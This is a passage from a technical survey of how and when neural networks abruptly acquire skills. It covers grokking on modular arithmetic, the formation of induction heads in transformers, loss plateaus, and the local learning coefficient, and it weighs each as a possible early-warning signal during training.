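The same analysis works on other tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine permutations and found that they used a generalised form of the rotation algorithm, with small matrices in place of rotations. Restricted and excluded loss again showed phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, though these partly overlapped.

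### Why this is not yet a forecast

Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies to compute either measure, and they got them from the finished network. These frequencies vary with the random seed. Four other runs with the same training setup each ended up with three or four, mostly different from the first run's five. Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation in their permutation networks. Across 50 seeds, the networks learned different numbers and sets of matrices. The order of learning also varied, and one network generalised in two separate jumps as it learned different matrices. A measure built from one finished network therefore can't simply be applied to another, even one trained on the same task.

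A footnote in Nanda and colleagues' paper describes a way to measure excluded loss without the finished network. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so one can compute the excluded loss for each and take the largest. The resulting curves look much like the originals. But a researcher would still have to know beforehand that the network would solve the task with waves. Others have since tried geometric and spectral signals that don't rely on reverse-engineering the task.

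Even a good measure of progress does not show when the transition to generalisation will happen. In all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs, the network finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each run. The researchers say they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them predict the timing of the transition. They did not choose a level of their measures that would trigger a warning, so they reported no lead times or false alarms.

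One of their runs is a rough test for false alarms. Without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose after memorisation and the network never generalised, which is how a good signal should behave. But this is only one run, and it may have stopped too early. Power and colleagues' division network also trained without weight decay, and it generalised after far more steps.

### Competition between two solutions

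In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network abandons a solution that already fits every training example because a circuit that memorises competes with one that generalises, and weight decay determines which prevails.

The network trains on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. That probability never reaches 1, so the loss keeps pushing the right answer's score upwards. Larger scores generally need larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. The best compromise puts most of the weight into whichever circuit yields the highest score for its size. Varma and colleagues call the score a circuit yields for its size its *efficiency*, and measure size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

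Grokking then requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker, then weight decay gradually shifts the norm to the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues built a toy model with both properties, and it grokked. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they let both circuits learn equally fast, the test loss fell straight away.

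The toy model also shows how a gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden one in its score. Each circuit adds its strength to the score of the answer it favours. On a training example both favour the right answer, and on a new example the memorising circuit favours a wrong one. Suppose the two strengths always add up to 20. When the generalising circuit has 8 and the memorising circuit 12, the right answer to a new example gets a probability of about 2%. At 10 each it gets 50%, and at 12 and 8 it gets 98%. So a fifth of the handover produces nearly all of the jump, while the training loss doesn't change at all. (The test loss would fall throughout such a handover. In Nanda and colleagues' network it stayed flat until cleanup, so this arithmetic leaves part of the delay unexplained.)

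Varma and colleagues also worked out when training should favour the generalising circuit. A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so the weight norm it needs grows with the size of the data set. The rotation algorithm needs the same weight norm for 2,000 pairs as for 10,000. The generalising circuit therefore needs the smaller norm only when the data set exceeds some critical size.

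They tested this on the same addition task. To measure the parameter norm needed for memorising, they trained networks on random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. To measure the norm needed for generalising, they used networks trained on large amounts of data, in which rotation accounted for over 95% of the output. Memorising needed a larger norm as the data set grew, but generalising did not.

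The critical size also implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued training them on only a small part of it. Although the networks had nothing new to learn, their accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero when that part was below a certain size. As they had predicted, this cut-off was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, since weight decay affects both circuits alike.

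A stranger prediction was that training near the critical data size could leave a network with a mixture of the two circuits. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, and one of those networks levelled off at 83% accuracy long after it had fitted its training data. Nobody had reported either behaviour before, so confirming these predictions is better evidence than fitting known curves. However, the predictions cover only which circuit a network ends up with at a given data size. Varma and colleagues say they have not explained why the generalising circuit develops slowly or why the delay grows so steeply as data shrinks.

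The account also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient training mildly favors efficient solutions even without weight decay, so these solutions would still take over, only more slowly. They did not test this.

### Which networks grok

If grokking needs memorising to be faster than generalising, a network that memorises slowly shouldn't grok. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by varying network size. They trained small transformers on half of a division table and measured, for each size, how many epochs the network took to generalise and how many an identical network took to memorise the same amount of random data.

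Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the whole training set. As networks grew, the time to memorise fell more steeply than the time to generalise. The size at which the two times became equal was a good predictor of the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, it ranked the onset sizes almost perfectly, but it was typically 48% too large, and the error varied with the task and the training settings.

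Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated. According to the formulas, no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because the data set would be too big to memorise quickly. They tested larger primes and found that the region of consistent grokking did shrink, with five cases at 173, 181 and 191 and none by 193. The prediction therefore roughly held outside the fitted range. The method is of little help with a single new network, because it requires the time to generalise as an input, and measuring that means training the network until it has generalised.

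### What sets the length of the delay

At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. In Nanda and colleagues' setting that is 0.1% per step, which by itself would halve the weights in about 690 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the delay before generalisation as the time this shrinking takes to reduce the weight norm from its value after memorisation to that of the generalising solution. The delay should then be inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate, and grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, all three relationships held fairly closely. Predicting the delay this way requires the norm of the generalising solution, which is known only from finished runs.

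*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay before generalising. In all 14, the norm fell steadily after memorisation, and the paper conjectures that the network generalises once the norm reaches 30–50% of its level at memorisation. Such a threshold would be a convenient warning sign, since anyone can compute the norm during training without understanding the task.

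Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found an even sharper threshold in the weight norm, then showed that it was misleading. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalised when the norm had fallen to about 55, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold, but a tenfold change in learning rate barely changed it.

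Then, once the network had memorised, they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that level. The table gives the median number of steps before the network generalised, over 16 seeds, at the lowest and highest learning rates they used.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual level | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × usual level | 4,077 | 1,256 |
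| 1.15 × usual level | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × usual level | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at whatever weight norm they were held at, so the norm did not have to cross a threshold first. A higher norm only delayed generalisation. Up to about 1.25 times the usual norm, the delay grew exponentially, roughly tripling for each 15% increase. Rescaling the weights once had almost no effect, because training soon restored the norm.

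Truong and colleagues had previously reported that a high norm prevents grokking, but they had stopped their runs at 20,000 steps. At the lower learning rate, no network held at 1.30 had generalised by then, but most had by 30,000 steps. A count of false alarms in the shorter runs would therefore have wrongly included alarms that were only early.

The weight norm may not directly cause the delay in generalisation. Larger weights also produce larger scores, which make the network more certain of its memorised answers. As the probability of those answers approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks, leaving less to drive further change. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the effects of the norm and the score size by dividing the scores by a fixed number before computing the loss, which doesn't change the norm. With the norm held 15%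 above its usual level, the median time to generalise rose from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Bringing the scores back to their usual size removed 83% of the added delay, and 89% in a second task with a different modulus. The time to memorise barely changed.

The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, which fixes how large the scores should be, holding the norm high still lengthened the delay, but only about half as much, and Truong could not identify how it did so. With cross-entropy, the size of the scores accounted for 97% of the variation in delay across a range of settings. Those scores were measured at the moment of generalisation, so the relationship describes finished runs and does not show when a run in progress will generalise.

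### From small tables to language models

These experiments establish causes better than observing training alone can. Truong and colleagues compare runs that start from the same weights and use the same training examples, so the difference in timing must come from the intervention. However, several findings depend on the experiments' unusual conditions.

The networks train on a few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay between fitting and generalising disappears when the supply of training data is unlimited. They trained a transformer on five-digit addition with a constant supply of new problems, so it had nothing to memorise, and its training and test losses fell together. The losses still fell in abrupt steps, as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer at different times. When it had only 700 problems to train on,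 it grokked. Language models mostly train on new text during pretraining, so one would expect abrupt gains without the long delay, although researchers have looked for grokking-like patterns there too.

Weight decay in these experiments is also much stronger than is usual for language models. The findings about the norm also depend on the network's design. Most language models use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. When Truong and colleagues added it to a small transformer, the total norm at generalisation was no longer consistent, and holding any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect on when the network generalised. On sparse parity, the norm at which networks generalised shifted with the amount of data, and a high norm delayed generalisation no more than weak weight decay did.

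Each of these networks also learns only one skill, so a single number such as the weight norm can track it. In a language model, that number would combine the effects of everything the model is learning. Varma and colleagues add that the jump is sharp only because arithmetic offers a memorising solution and a fully general one with nothing in between. Language involves many circuits, such as those for spelling and grammar, which they expect to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form.

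## Experiments on induction heads

Induction heads form in both small test networks and full-sized language models, so researchers can compare the same transition at very different scales. The circuit is also simple enough to trace by hand.

### How the circuit works

Suppose a model reads the tokens "cat 7 dog 3 cat" and has to predict the next one. The sensible guess is 7, because 7 followed "cat" the first time. The model makes this prediction at the last token, but the answer is at position 2. An attention head decides how much weight to give each earlier token by comparing the current token's query with the earlier token's key. At first, the representation of "7" contains no information about "cat", so its key cannot match the query.

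A previous-token head in an earlier layer removes this obstacle. It attends from each position to the token just before it and adds a copy of that token to the information stored at the position.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | nothing |
| 2 | 7 | preceded by "cat" |
| 3 | dog | preceded by "7" |
| 4 | 3 | preceded by "dog" |
| 5 | cat | preceded by "3" |

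The current token, at position 5, is "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to position 2 because the token before it is also "cat". The head then copies the token at position 2, which raises the probability of 7 as the next token.

This rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers test for it by showing the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current one the first time. The average is the head's prefix-matching score.

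Olsson and colleagues also found evidence that induction heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can be built differently. The earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head moves that position forward by one. A monitor that looked only for previous-token heads could miss an induction head built this way.

### Evidence from 34 language models

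Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer networks to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They trained each model once. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model over 10,000 steps, but saved snapshots of the six full-scale models only each time the number of steps doubled.

During the transition, the loss briefly falls faster than it did just before or after, leaving a bump in a curve that otherwise steadily flattens. Models gain over 75% of their final in-context learning during the bump, and one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, have no bump. Some predictions get worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, which is the mistake a copying mechanism would make.

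The timing of the transition is less precise than the usual figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests. Olsson and colleagues put it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in their description of the small models. The learning rate in those runs rose until 1.5 billion tokens, a standard precaution called warm-up. Olsson and colleagues do not think a scheduled change set off the transition, but a warm-up that ended inside the window could well have affected its timing.

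"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, and rates the strength of each. The ratings below are for the modest claim that the heads cause some of the improvement.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| The heads form as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
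| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| The same heads also match abstract patterns | Not rated | Plausibility only |
| Researchers can explain how the heads work | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
| Small and large models behave alike | Not rated | Analogy only |

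"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a change to attention in which each key blended a token with the one before it, so the model no longer needed a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. So at least in small models, when in-context learning appears depends partly on how long the previous-token head takes to form.

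The removal test is the strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time in the small models, more than 50,000 times. In the models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The evidence is weaker for small models that also have ordinary neuron layers, because attention and neuron layers could be producing in-context learning together.

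For large models, Olsson and colleagues had few snapshots and did not test the effect of removing heads. Most of these models were saved at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two events between the same pair of snapshots may be far apart in training. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model learns at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Induction heads would then appear at the time of the change without causing it.

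### Holding parts of the circuit in place

Removing a head from a trained model shows what the head does, but not why it took so long to form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates this by holding chosen internal signals at fixed values from the first training step while the rest of the network learns. The method, called *clamping*, was inspired by optogenetics, a technique in which neuroscientists control living neurons with light.

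Their network had two attention layers. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two pictures again. The network had to give that picture's label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorise them. With five possible labels, random guessing scores 20%. The network soon reached 50% by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a long time, and then jumped to 99.99%. It also succeeded on characters it had never trained on.

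Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with different parts of the finished circuit already in place.

| Held in place from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token head's attention pattern | Much the same plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
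| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth fall, no plateau |

They concluded that three parts have to be in place. The first layer must attend to the previous token and pass it on, the induction head must match the current token against what the first layer passed on, and it must copy the right token to the output. Each part improves smoothly if the other two are already there. A jump appears when all three have to develop together, as with the product of three weights. Earlier researchers had mostly taken copying for granted.

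The second row of the table shows that the plateau remained even when the model was given a perfect previous-token attention pattern at step zero. Howe uses the formation of the previous-token head as an early warning, and these results suggest that its lead time would depend on how far the other parts are from forming.

That remaining time depends on the data. The network took longer to learn matching when Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when they used more labels. Neither change slowed the other part, but both delayed the jump. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. Each part also learned much faster by itself than the whole circuit did, so short runs that train one part might show how a change of data would affect a long run. They did not test this as a way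 to forecast, and it would work only for a skill whose circuit is already understood, because clamping requires the signals that the finished circuit produces.

Many of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and they were largely redundant. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head active, and also with only the others active. Removing one head at a time can therefore make a working head look useless. Monitoring a single head chosen in advance is also a poor idea. When Singh and colleagues trained the network repeatedly from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active each time, every head eventually learned the task, but the jump came at a different time for each.

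### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the same three parts mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their simplified two-layer transformer reads *N* items, each paired with a label, and then has to give the label of one of the items. If each item is represented by *D* numbers, the network has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 for *D* = 64.

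They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, which they call pseudo-parameters, whatever the values of *D* and *N*. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction, so that rotating all the items, for example, gives an equally likely set. The average gradient then has no preferred direction either, which leaves each block of the weight matrix with only one or two adjustable numbers. Ordinary small-batch training on random data produced weights with the predicted structure.

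Only three of the 19 became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item with the right label, and the third copies that label to the output. Training these three with the other 16 held at zero gave almost the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop.

With a few more simplifications, Muşat and colleagues proved the order in which the three grow. Copying grows first. An untrained attention layer averages everything in the context, and that average contains a faint trace of the correct label, so copying it to the output lowers the loss a little. Matching can only start to improve once copying works, and its signal is even fainter. Previous-token attention comes last and grows quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use it. Copying takes time proportional to *N*, while matching and previous-token attention take time proportional to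 *N*². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time before in-context learning appears.

In the language models that Howe examined, by contrast, the previous-token head forms before the model can do induction. This is probably because, in ordinary text, the previous token helps to predict the next one even without the rest of the circuit, so the head is useful from early in training. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the head is useless until the other parts of the circuit exist. An alarm based on this head could therefore give a useful lead time in language models but none in Muşat and colleagues' network, although both end up with the same circuit.

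### Timing from the training configuration

All the signals described so far require looking inside the network during training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict the timing of the transition from the batch size *B* (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens in each sequence), both of which a developer chooses before training starts.

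They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. They added six models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, which all used *B* = 1,024 and *C* = 2,048. For each model they plotted the best prefix-matching score against training time, fitted three straight segments to the curve (flat, rising, flat) and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. A regression on 35 models then gave

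tokens at emergence = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38.

Predicted and observed values correlated at *r* = 0.986. The number of weights made no significant difference, from 50 million up to 6.9 billion.

For the Pythia settings, e^13.26 is about 574,000, 1,024^0.63 is about 79 and 2,048^0.38 is about 18. Their product is about 0.82 billion tokens. A Pythia step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads should begin to form near step 390.

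*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to about 6 billion tokens into training, more than seven times later than the law does. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The law gives the point at which the score starts to rise, and other researchers may not count the heads as formed until they are well established. The windows that Olsson and colleagues reported for different models lie between the two figures.

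The change is also hard to measure in Pythia, because the public checkpoints are sparse where induction seems to form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 (roughly 2 to 21 billion tokens) too far apart to follow the transition, so it retrained a 14-million-weight Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps.

The law itself may also be wrong for large batches. According to the formula, a larger batch always means fewer steps before emergence, but in Aoyama and colleagues' runs the number of steps changed little beyond a batch of 128. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads emerged after about 970 steps at *B* = 128 and about 810 at *B* = 512. If the number of steps stays near 800 for larger batches, Pythia's induction heads would emerge at around 1.7 billion tokens.

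The formula also leaves out the learning rate. The 29 models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves all used the same peak rate, with a warm-up lasting 1% of training. The small models of Olsson and colleagues make a rough outside test. They used about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, or roughly 128 sequences. The law gives a little under 0.4 billion tokens for those settings, but the transition came at 1 to 3 billion. At 0.4 billion tokens the learning rate in those runs had reached only about a quarter of its peak, which may account for much of the delay. (A context of 8,192 is also four times the longest one used in the fit.)

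The high correlation is therefore less impressive. All six Pythia models share one configuration, so the law gives the same figure for each of them, and they amount to roughly one test at the large end of the range. They were also used to fit the law. When Aoyama and colleagues left out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted those from the rest, the fit explained 77% to 93% of the variation. That is a good result, but most of the models were small and trained with one recipe.

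The finding that model size does not matter may be more useful than the formula. Howe likewise found that the Pythia models all jump at the same token count. If this holds, a developer could train a very small model with the batch, context and learning-rate schedule planned for a large one, and expect induction heads to form at about the same token count in both. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their law to finished runs and did not test this method on a new run.

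Neither method can distinguish between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, and the number of steps before emergence had a standard deviation of 2% to 16%. The law predicts the same emergence step for all runs with the same settings. It also predicts only when induction heads emerge. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt suggesting that other heads are mainly responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

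The law and the theory seem to disagree about long contexts. Under the law, doubling *C* cuts the number of steps by about a third, whereas Muşat and colleagues expect the time to emergence to grow with the square of the number of pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences of ordinary text help by putting more tokens into each step and containing more repetition, but that they also give the head more places to search. In their runs, emergence seemed to come later again at the longest contexts, so the law may hold only until the benefits level off.

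### Whether the heads form at all

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads appear, but whether they appear depends mostly on how text repeats in the training data. Aoyama and colleagues describe this repetition with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "cat 7 dog 3 cat 7 dog 5", three of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.375. The second "cat" and the second "7" are followed by the same tokens as the first time, but the second "dog" is not, so the reliability is two-thirds.

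They generated artificial text with chosen values of both and trained 60 small models on it. When one token in ten was a repeat, heads formed at every reliability they tried from 30% upwards. When reliability was 10%, no heads formed even if repeats were very common. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

A reliability of about 20% is enough at a frequency of 50%, but it has to be almost 90% at a frequency of 1%. This makes sense because a head that copies the old successor will usually be wrong if repeated tokens rarely have the same successor.

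These thresholds do not carry over directly to real text. In 64-token sequences from the web data, frequency averaged about 17% and reliability only 7%, well short of the boundary, but induction heads still formed in models trained on such sequences. This may be because repetition in real text is uneven, so a few highly repetitive passages provide most of the training signal.

In a separate experiment on real text, Aoyama and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by keeping batch and context size fixed and varying the share of sequences that contained any repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, the score rose more steeply and ended higher, but its starting point did not change significantly. No induction heads formed when only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

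Repetition may not be sufficient either. In other artificial languages, the prefix-matching score stayed low when the underlying rule chose each token independently of the one before, even when repeats were very frequent and reliable. Other measures showed some copying in those languages, and Aoyama and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only in the language that combined groups of similar words with the skewed word frequencies of natural language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

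These results suggest that researchers can build a blocked run by making repeats in the text less reliable, which changes the text less than removing all repetition would.

### What happens during the plateau

A model on a plateau usually does better than chance, as Singh and colleagues' network did when it chose between the two labels it had seen. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for features that such plateaus share. In their main task, a moving sum, the network reads 16 numbers, repeats the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on fresh examples at every step, so the plateau was not a case of grokking.

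They found four features:

- **Partial solutions.** The network soon gave the first output correctly, since that only requires copying, and got most of the others wrong. In multi-digit addition, the equivalent was the leading digit, which shows whether the sum carries over into an extra place.
- **Repeated outputs.** Within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Untrained networks did not do this.
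- **Near-parallel hidden states.** The hidden state is the list of numbers that a network holds for each position. The average cosine similarity between positions, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, rose to about 0.95. The network was treating nearly all output positions alike.
- **Slowly improving attention.** The share of attention on the correct inputs rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and had already begun to rise while the loss was almost flat.

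Interventions showed that attention was the bottleneck. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start of training, the plateau shortened and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Weakening attention on those inputs prolonged the plateau. Networks that started with the finished attention weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) had no significant plateau. Supplying the finished neuron layer or the embeddings alone made little difference. Gopalani and Hu do not know why attention is so slow to learn.

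The attention measure gives advance warning, but a researcher can compute it only by knowing which inputs the finished network will attend to. Measuring repetition and similarity requires no knowledge of the solution, but the form they take depends on the task. In a running-total task whose correct answers never repeat side by side, the network used only a few different tokens over and over, which a count of adjacent repeats would have missed. Gopalani and Hu also mention the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss, as another way to divide training into stages.

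They then checked whether the same symptoms occur in real language models. They gave 100 easy science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and had them generate eight tokens for each question. Before training, the similarity between hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few steps it was above 0.9 in all four models, and many answers just repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest public checkpoint, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

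The fall in similarity in OLMo-2 shows that the model left this early state during those 450 steps. Gopalani and Hu did not compare the timing of the fall with the arrival of induction heads or any other skill, so they could not say how much warning it would give. The model may also have been learning many things at once then, and a single average over hidden states cannot separate them.

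## Loss-landscape measures as warning signals

Most of the signals from these experiments depend on knowing what the network will learn. Nanda and colleagues needed the frequencies of a finished arithmetic circuit, and a prefix-matching score is useful only to someone who expects an induction head. The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible weight settings, and researchers can study its shape around any network, on any task. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of a coming transition in that shape or in closely related quantities.

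### The local learning coefficient

A network that multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, to reach a target of 1 has zero loss at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and every other point on the curve *ab* = 1. The weights can move along this curve without changing the loss, a property researchers call degeneracy. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures it.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a minimum of the loss is. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then as ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, where the exponent λ is the LLC. A lower LLC means greater degeneracy, with more nearby settings that are almost as good.

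With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss is below ε for any *w* between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^½, so the LLC is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^¼ and the LLC is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval 100-fold for *w*² but only 10-fold for *w*⁴.

| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 |
| *w*₁², with *w*₂ unused | ½ |
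| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | ½ |
| *w*₁² × *w*₂⁴ | ¼ |
| (1 − *ab*)², near *a* = *b* = 1 | ½ |

An ordinary bowl in *d* dimensions has an LLC of *d*/2, so the LLC is roughly half the number of weights that matter. The bowl's steepness doesn't affect the LLC. A loss of 100*w*² confines *w* to a narrower interval than *w*² does, but both intervals shrink at the same rate as the allowed loss falls, so the LLC is ½ in both cases. Curvature measures, by contrast, depend mostly on the steepest directions.

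Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of two small transformers. Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space of millions of weights, so they used an estimator that Lau and colleagues had developed. It starts at a saved checkpoint and takes a random walk of a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Each step combines random noise, a push downhill on the loss and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

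LLC ≈ *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where *n* is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. In an ordinary bowl, the noise raises the average loss by *d*/(2*n*β), so the formula gives *d*/2, as it should. Where the landscape is more degenerate, the noise has more harmless directions to move in and the loss rises less.

The definition assumes that the network is at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training as long as the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they have no theory of why. If the pull is too weak, the random walk escapes to parameters with lower loss and the estimate is useless. They also had to tune the sampler. Settings that work late in training can fail on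 earlier checkpoints, where the landscape is more complicated, so someone monitoring a run in progress might have to retune it.

### A trade-off that can produce a sudden switch

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models with degenerate weights. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a path through the landscape. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises all of them as examples arrive. Each region of the landscape then has a free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy holds nearly all of the probability. Leaving out smaller terms, Watanabe's formula is

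free energy = *n* × loss + LLC × log *n*.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 40.

| Examples, *n* | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 366 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,268 |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 |

The accurate solution becomes more probable than the simple one at about 31,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 30,000 examples the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 32,000 they are about 6,600 to 1 in favour of the accurate one. Neither solution changes between these two points, so this kind of jump can happen without gradual growth beforehand.

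Someone who knew both losses and both LLCs could compute the switching point in advance, although not very precisely. If the gap in loss were 0.009 instead of 0.010, the switch would come at about 35,000 examples. In practice, researchers can't directly measure the loss or the LLC of the better solution while the network is still using the simple one.

It is also unclear how far the formula applies to ordinary training. It depends on the number of training examples, not the number of training steps, and gradient training follows a single path that can stay in a region long after a Bayesian learner would have left. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy to motivate their method, and cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. In those networks, Bayesian learning and gradient training both jumped between ways of encoding the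 data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did.

### Stages in two small transformers

One of Hoogland and colleagues' two networks was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no neuron layers, the design in which Olsson and colleagues had found the clearest evidence about induction heads. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from its context. Each sequence contained input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule from earlier pairs to predict the next output.

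They divided each run at plateaus, where the LLC curve briefly stops rising or falling, and looked for what had changed between one plateau and the next.

| Network | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
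| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression network | 0–1,000 | Learns the best answer that ignores the context |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
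| | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The match between stages and skills is fairly good evidence that the LLC responds to real changes inside a network, but much weaker evidence that it can give early warning. The stages occurred in the same order across five seeds for each network, though in three of the language model's five runs the last stage split into two.

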